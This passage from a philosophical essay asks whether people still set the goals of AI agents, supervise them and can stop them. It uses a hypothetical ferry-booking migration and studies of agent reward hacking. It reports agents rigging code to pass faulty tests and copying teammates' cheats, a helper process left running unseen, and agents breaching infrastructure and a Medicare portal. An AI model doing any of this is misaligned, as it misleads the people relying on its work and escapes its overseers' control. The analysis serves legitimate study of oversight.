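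None of these experiments isolates the wording. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) came closer. Participants read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. One version used humanlike descriptions, such as "smart engines" that "make predictions", and the other said that companies use algorithms to make predictions. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by how responsible each was for various harms. The study had 815 participants in total, and the evidence favoured no meaningful difference between the two versions.

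That result is weaker for responsibility than for other topics. To check that reading could change people's minds, Hou and colleagues gave 97 of the participants articles about the catastrophic dangers of AI. The articles made people gloomier about AI's effect on society, but had little or no effect on how they ranked users and developers, so the rankings may be hard to shift with any reading. Also, participants in the main comparison read about AI in general, whereas a company that blames its "agent" is describing the specific system that did the harm. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) reports that wording can make a difference.

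There is better evidence that people blame a machine more when it has more freedom to decide. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020) found that people assigned more responsibility and punishment to autonomous AI systems and robots than to supervised ones, even though they mostly thought the machines were unaware of their actions. A company could therefore gain more by stressing how much its product decides for itself than by calling it an agent. But these findings are about whom people blame, and people can be wrong about who deserves it.

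### Responsibility without a theory of agency

The arguments for responsibility gaps rely on the claim that only humans can answer for what machines do, so they do not count against it. Sparrow and Danaher both need the premise that the machine cannot answer for what it does, because if it could, it could be held responsible and there would be no gap.

Young's view would support the responsibility claim, since a machine that never acts has no actions to answer for. But the claim could be true even if machines act, since a small child acts and still cannot answer for much. Nyholm's idea of collaboration is not enough to establish the claim, because adults who work under supervision still answer for what they do. He excludes the car from responsibility because it cannot understand criticism and respond with reasons, and this reason would apply equally if the car acted entirely alone.

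The claim therefore depends on what a machine would need to answer for something. Sparrow requires that it be able to suffer, because he ties responsibility to punishment. This seems too demanding, since we could still ask a person who could not suffer to explain a lie and put it right. Nyholm's requirement is more plausible, but machines can more easily appear to meet it. A car in 2017 could not discuss its driving, whereas a chatbot can now respond to a complaint with an explanation and an apology. People dispute whether the chatbot understands the complaint, and neither collaborative agency nor Young's performative agency helps to settle that.

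Anyone who thinks companies can answer for harm in their own right should say that only humans *and their organisations* can answer for what machines do. When Google said "we", a company was accepting responsibility. Courts make companies pay, and philosophers who think companies are agents may say that they can deserve blame as well. But Danaher points out that after the 2008 financial crisis, many people were not satisfied with fines for banks and wanted individual bankers to suffer.

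A court deciding who should pay for the cyclist's broken leg would want to know what the company had learned from its tests and what it had told the passenger. The court could find out both without deciding whether the car had acted or who had acted with it.

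## Whether people still start, supervise and manage today's AI agents

Nyholm's conclusion that a machine acts under human authority depends on who sets its goal, who watches it, and who can stop or change it. For the cars of 2017, he could fairly assume that people did all three. That assumption needs checking again because an AI agent in 2026 may work for hours with nobody watching and pass parts of the job to other agents.

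Marit looks after the booking software of a ferry company. At nine she tells an AI agent to move the system to a new payment provider by the end of the day. She also tells it not to alter customer records or rig the tests, which are small programs that check whether the rest of the code works. The agent makes a plan and starts four more agents: one for payments, one for refunds, one for testing, and one to review what the others write. Marit goes to a meeting while they work.

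### How much an agent can do alone

Current models can do a day's work, at least when the result is easy to check. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on METR's new, harder tasks. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

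Models do worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Agents also seem to manage much shorter tasks in ordinary work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from benchmark scores with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For September's best models, the extrapolation gave a task length of 26.7 hours at an 80 per cent success rate. This was 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate, which works out at about twelve minutes. The two figures are less contradictory than they look, because benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and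 a way to check the answer, while real requests are often vague and sometimes impossible. Even so, Marit would probably still have to help to get a finished payment system by five o'clock.

This unreliability matters for Nyholm's account because it keeps people involved. If an agent often gets stuck, somebody has to check what it is doing. As agents improve, people will have less reason to check, even if they remain just as able to.

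### Who sets the goal

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes three levels of work that the company gives its staff as they gain experience. Beginners carry out tasks someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken export button. More experienced employees receive a goal and design the approach, and the most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. Marit's instruction belongs to the middle level because she chose the goal and left the approach to the agent, much as Nyholm's traveller chooses the destination and leaves the driving to the car.

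People mostly keep the high-level decisions for themselves. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use agents, people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what the agents write. Google DeepMind has handed over more. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* that the lab's agents decide which experiments to run for the next Gemini model and manage part of its computing budget, though the lab has not disclosed how large a part. But people decided to build that model, so the agents are choosing experiments for somebody else's project, as a junior scientist might.

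The refunds agent in Marit's team is a less straightforward case, because it took its goal from the lead agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) note in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that the party directing an AI agent is usually human but could be another AI system. Marit's aim could still reach the refunds agent, just as a general's aim can reach a private through a long chain of orders, but only if each link passes on what matters. Marit wants customers to get their money back. If the lead agent truthfully tells the refunds agent that it will accept any code that passes the tests, the refunds agent's target becomes passing the tests, which is slightly different.

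A single sentence can have a large effect on whether AI agents cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that no correct solution could pass it. Agents could submit correct code that failed, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that produced the output the faulty test required, which their instructions forbade. Some agents read that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Of these 68 agents, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 that did not read this. Neither group had seen any other agent cheat.

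So the first condition holds fully for the lead agent and only partly for the refunds agent. A person set the goal that the refunds agent's work is supposed to serve, but no person set the goal the agent is working towards.

### Who watches

Marit can open a log of everything the five agents do, but she reads none of it while she is in her meeting. Most descriptions of humans "in charge" of AI establish only that they can supervise it, not that they actually do.

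Agents do so much work that watching them closely is impractical. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday, or about 25 hours for each eight-hour day, and the researchers also have their own work to do. Anyone supervising on that scale has to rely on summaries, samples and automatic checks.

People do step in, though. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model, found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. At OpenAI, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. These figures are good evidence that people are more than nominally involved, since it is hard to steer an agent without noticing something about what it is doing. They are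 weaker evidence that people supervise the work throughout. A programmer who contributes one file may not have read the agent's other twenty, and someone who corrects the agent in the second hour may not be watching it in the sixth.

Much of the remaining supervision happens after the work is done. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that AI generates three quarters of Google's new code, which human developers then review. Boonstra (2026), a software engineer at Google Cloud, writes that the bottleneck has moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. *Balancing AI tensions*, from DORA, a research programme on how teams build software, describes a "verification tax", in which the time engineers save on writing code goes into checking it. In DORA's 2025 survey, 30 per cent of developers had little or no trust in code from AI. A long queue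 of unread changes gives developers a reason to hurry, even when they distrust the code and have reason to read it carefully.

Marit has six thousand changed lines to review. Whether she approves them in a minute or studies them for a week, the company's records will show the same approval. To know whether she is actually supervising, the company would need to know how often she sends work back, whether she can explain a change she approved, and whether she would catch an error that a colleague had planted.

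Another AI system can also watch the agents, and may do it very well. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer read the agents' code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. If Marit reads the reviewing agent's reports and acts on them, she is still supervising the refunds agent indirectly. If she doesn't, the refunds agent's supervisor is not human. Nyholm's definition of supervised agency doesn't require the supervising authority to be human, so the refunds agent could meet it even though the dependence claim, that machines act only under people, is false of that agent.

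### Who can stop or change it

Marit has a stop button, and the company that supplies the model can withdraw or retrain it. Developers have shown they can use this power on a large scale. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and later restored it with more restrictions. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August, when early evidence suggested that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI restricted where the model could run, and the computing used for Astra in the affected research fell by 59.2 per cent the following week.

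However, the July shutdown came after the agents had done the damage, and people cannot stop a problem they don't know about. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported that the Australian government did not hear of it until September, so it could not have asked OpenAI to intervene in June. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

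Changing what a group of agents does can be harder than stopping the group. Suppose the refunds agent rigs its code to pass a faulty test, and Marit rejects the code at noon, after the other agents have seen it. In Vaid's teams, where agents could look at one another's work, 94 per cent of those that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Even when the AI reviewer had rejected nearly all the cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent.

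Warnings worked better. When one agent cheated and nobody objected, 61 of 80 agents cheated too. A message from an honest agent that named the faulty test and the rule reduced this to 12, and a second message reduced it to 2. But if the system had already accepted the cheat, 82 per cent of agents cheated even after a warning. So besides sending the refunds code back, Marit should tell all five agents that the test is faulty and remind them what she has forbidden, preferably before anything has passed.

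Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. When those networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the habit did not always last. Every task in the study was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results do not show how often agents cheat in companies. The models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a teammate's accepted cheat. How reliably agents follow Marit's instructions may depend as much on which model she uses as on how closely she watches them.

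Finally, suppose the testing agent started a small helper that tests a payment every hour and doesn't appear on Marit's screen. When she closes the job at five o'clock and goes home, the helper keeps running.

| Condition | Lead agent | Refunds agent | Forgotten helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person sets the goal | Fully: Marit set it | Partly: the lead agent derived it from Marit's | Not at all: the testing agent set it, and after five o'clock it serves nobody |
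| A person watches | Partly: Marit reads its summaries | Partly: the reviewing agent reads its code, and Marit sees a sample | Not at all |
| A person can stop or change it | Fully | Fully, provided that Marit's stop button also stops the agents under the lead agent | Partly: whoever runs the computers could, but nobody knows there is anything to stop |

The helper is in much the same position as the abandoned car that still drives to the shop, and one afternoon of carelessness was enough to put it there. Nyholm limited his account to machines that people control, so the helper is no counterexample to it. But one ordinary job can now include some machines that people control and others that they don't.

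### Why a car is easier to supervise

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe AI agents along four dimensions, which help explain why the conditions were easier to meet for cars. *Autonomy* is the capacity to act without external direction or control. *Efficacy* is how far a system can affect its surroundings, *goal complexity* is how complicated its goals can be, and *generality* is how wide a range of tasks it can handle. On their account, an agent need not have mental states like a person's.

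They apply the scheme to a Waymo self-driving car as well as to language models. The car has a good deal of autonomy because it can drive without anyone steering it, and a mistake at speed can kill. But it only drives, so its passengers know roughly what could go wrong and can tell whether they have arrived. Marit's lead agent may be no more autonomous than the car, but it is far more general. It can write code, send messages and start other agents, so it can go wrong in ways that have little to do with payments. Whoever supervises it has to watch for kinds of mistakes they may not have thought of.

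Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as a capacity, so an agent can have it without using it. If Marit spent the day approving every step, her agent would be able to act without direction but would not be doing so. When a developer describes a product as "highly autonomous", we therefore learn that supervision is optional but not whether it is happening, which is a good reason to ask. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly want levels of autonomy so that regulators can demand more monitoring of systems that act independently than of those that follow a fixed procedure.

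### Agents in the legal sense

Lawyers use "agent" for somebody who acts on behalf of somebody else, the *principal*, as an estate agent does for a person selling a house. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) uses agency law and the economics of delegation to analyse AI agents. According to a standard American statement of the law that Kolt cites, the relationship exists when both parties agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control.

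This resembles Nyholm's picture of work for another party's goal and under that party's authority. The legal model is looser about supervision, since in effect it requires only that the principal be able to supervise. A seller who goes on holiday is still the principal, and what the estate agent does that week still counts as done on the seller's behalf. The model is stricter in requiring the agent's consent. The conscript guarding the bridge never agreed to act for the army, and it is doubtful whether Marit's agent agreed to anything, even if it replied that it would be happy to help. An AI system is also not a legal person, so the legal model applies to AI agents only by analogy.

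Kolt finds the analogy useful because principals have always had certain problems with their agents. The agent usually knows more than the principal about what it has done. Its authority has unwritten limits, it may not be loyal, and it may delegate the work to others. Kolt imagines a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. This leaves open whether the agent may use any platform, how often it should check with the user, and whether it may hand over part of the work. Marit likewise never said whether her agent could start four others, let alone whether one of those could start a fifth.

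People traditionally deal with such problems by rewarding agents for good results, monitoring them, and enforcing their duties in court. Kolt doubts these methods will work well on AI agents, which make decisions very fast and in ways people cannot interpret. An estate agent who could lose a commission has a reason to behave when the seller is away. Marit can't withhold a commission from the refunds agent, so she relies more on monitoring, where the second condition is already weakest.

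### When an agent oversteps its instructions

The refunds agent rigged its code even though Marit had forbidden it. One could say that it is still collaborating with her, that it is a faulty instrument, or that it acted on its own in this matter.

People who break the rules of a joint project usually remain part of it. If two builders are putting up a wall and one skimps on the mortar after promising not to, they are still building it together, which is why the other is entitled to complain. Similarly, the refunds agent is still working on the job that Marit set. She can still stop it, and it will probably rewrite the code if she tells it to. On Nyholm's account, the cheating changes neither who set the overall goal nor who is in charge. But it is a strange way to collaborate, because it appears to advance the job without bringing Marit any closer to working refunds.

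The best evidence for calling the agent a faulty instrument is that its behaviour varies predictably with its circumstances. Vaid used released models unaltered, yet one sentence about acceptance made cheating far more common. An engineer would call that a defect with a known trigger, and would remove the sentence or buy a different model. This reading also directs attention to the people who can fix the defect. It is less convincing if it means that the agent did nothing. Vaid points out that people, too, break rules more readily after seeing others get away with it, and nobody concludes that they are defective tools. The cheating agents in Vaid's first experiment each wrote original code, whereas a faulty brake does not devise a new way to pass its inspection. As Köhler's police dogs show, an instrument can also be an agent, so the faulty-instrument reading need not conflict with the others.

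Nyholm's test, which is based on who initiated an activity and whose goals it serves, gives a reason to say that the refunds agent acted on its own. Marit did not ask for the cheat and had expressly ruled it out. An agent that departs from its instructions could be acting on its own, like the sheepdog that went after the neighbour's ducks. But the refunds agent may have had no goal other than finishing the job by the measure the lead agent supplied. It would also be odd to say that it acted "on its own" if it copied a teammate.

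Employment law has a useful distinction here. In 1834, an English judge held that a master is liable when a servant drives carelessly on the master's business, but not when the servant has gone off "on a frolic of his own". The refunds agent was doing Marit's business, though badly and by means she had forbidden, so I see the cheating as misconduct within her project. The forgotten helper is closer to the frolic, because the hourly payments it makes after five o'clock are not part of anyone's business.

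The agents that compromised OpenAI's infrastructure and the Medicare portal could have been acting for someone or acting alone. If the agent breached the portal to complete a task somebody had set, it was doing that person's work in an unacceptable way. If the breach served nothing that anyone had asked for, Nyholm's test implies that the agent acted alone, even if somebody could have switched it off at any moment.
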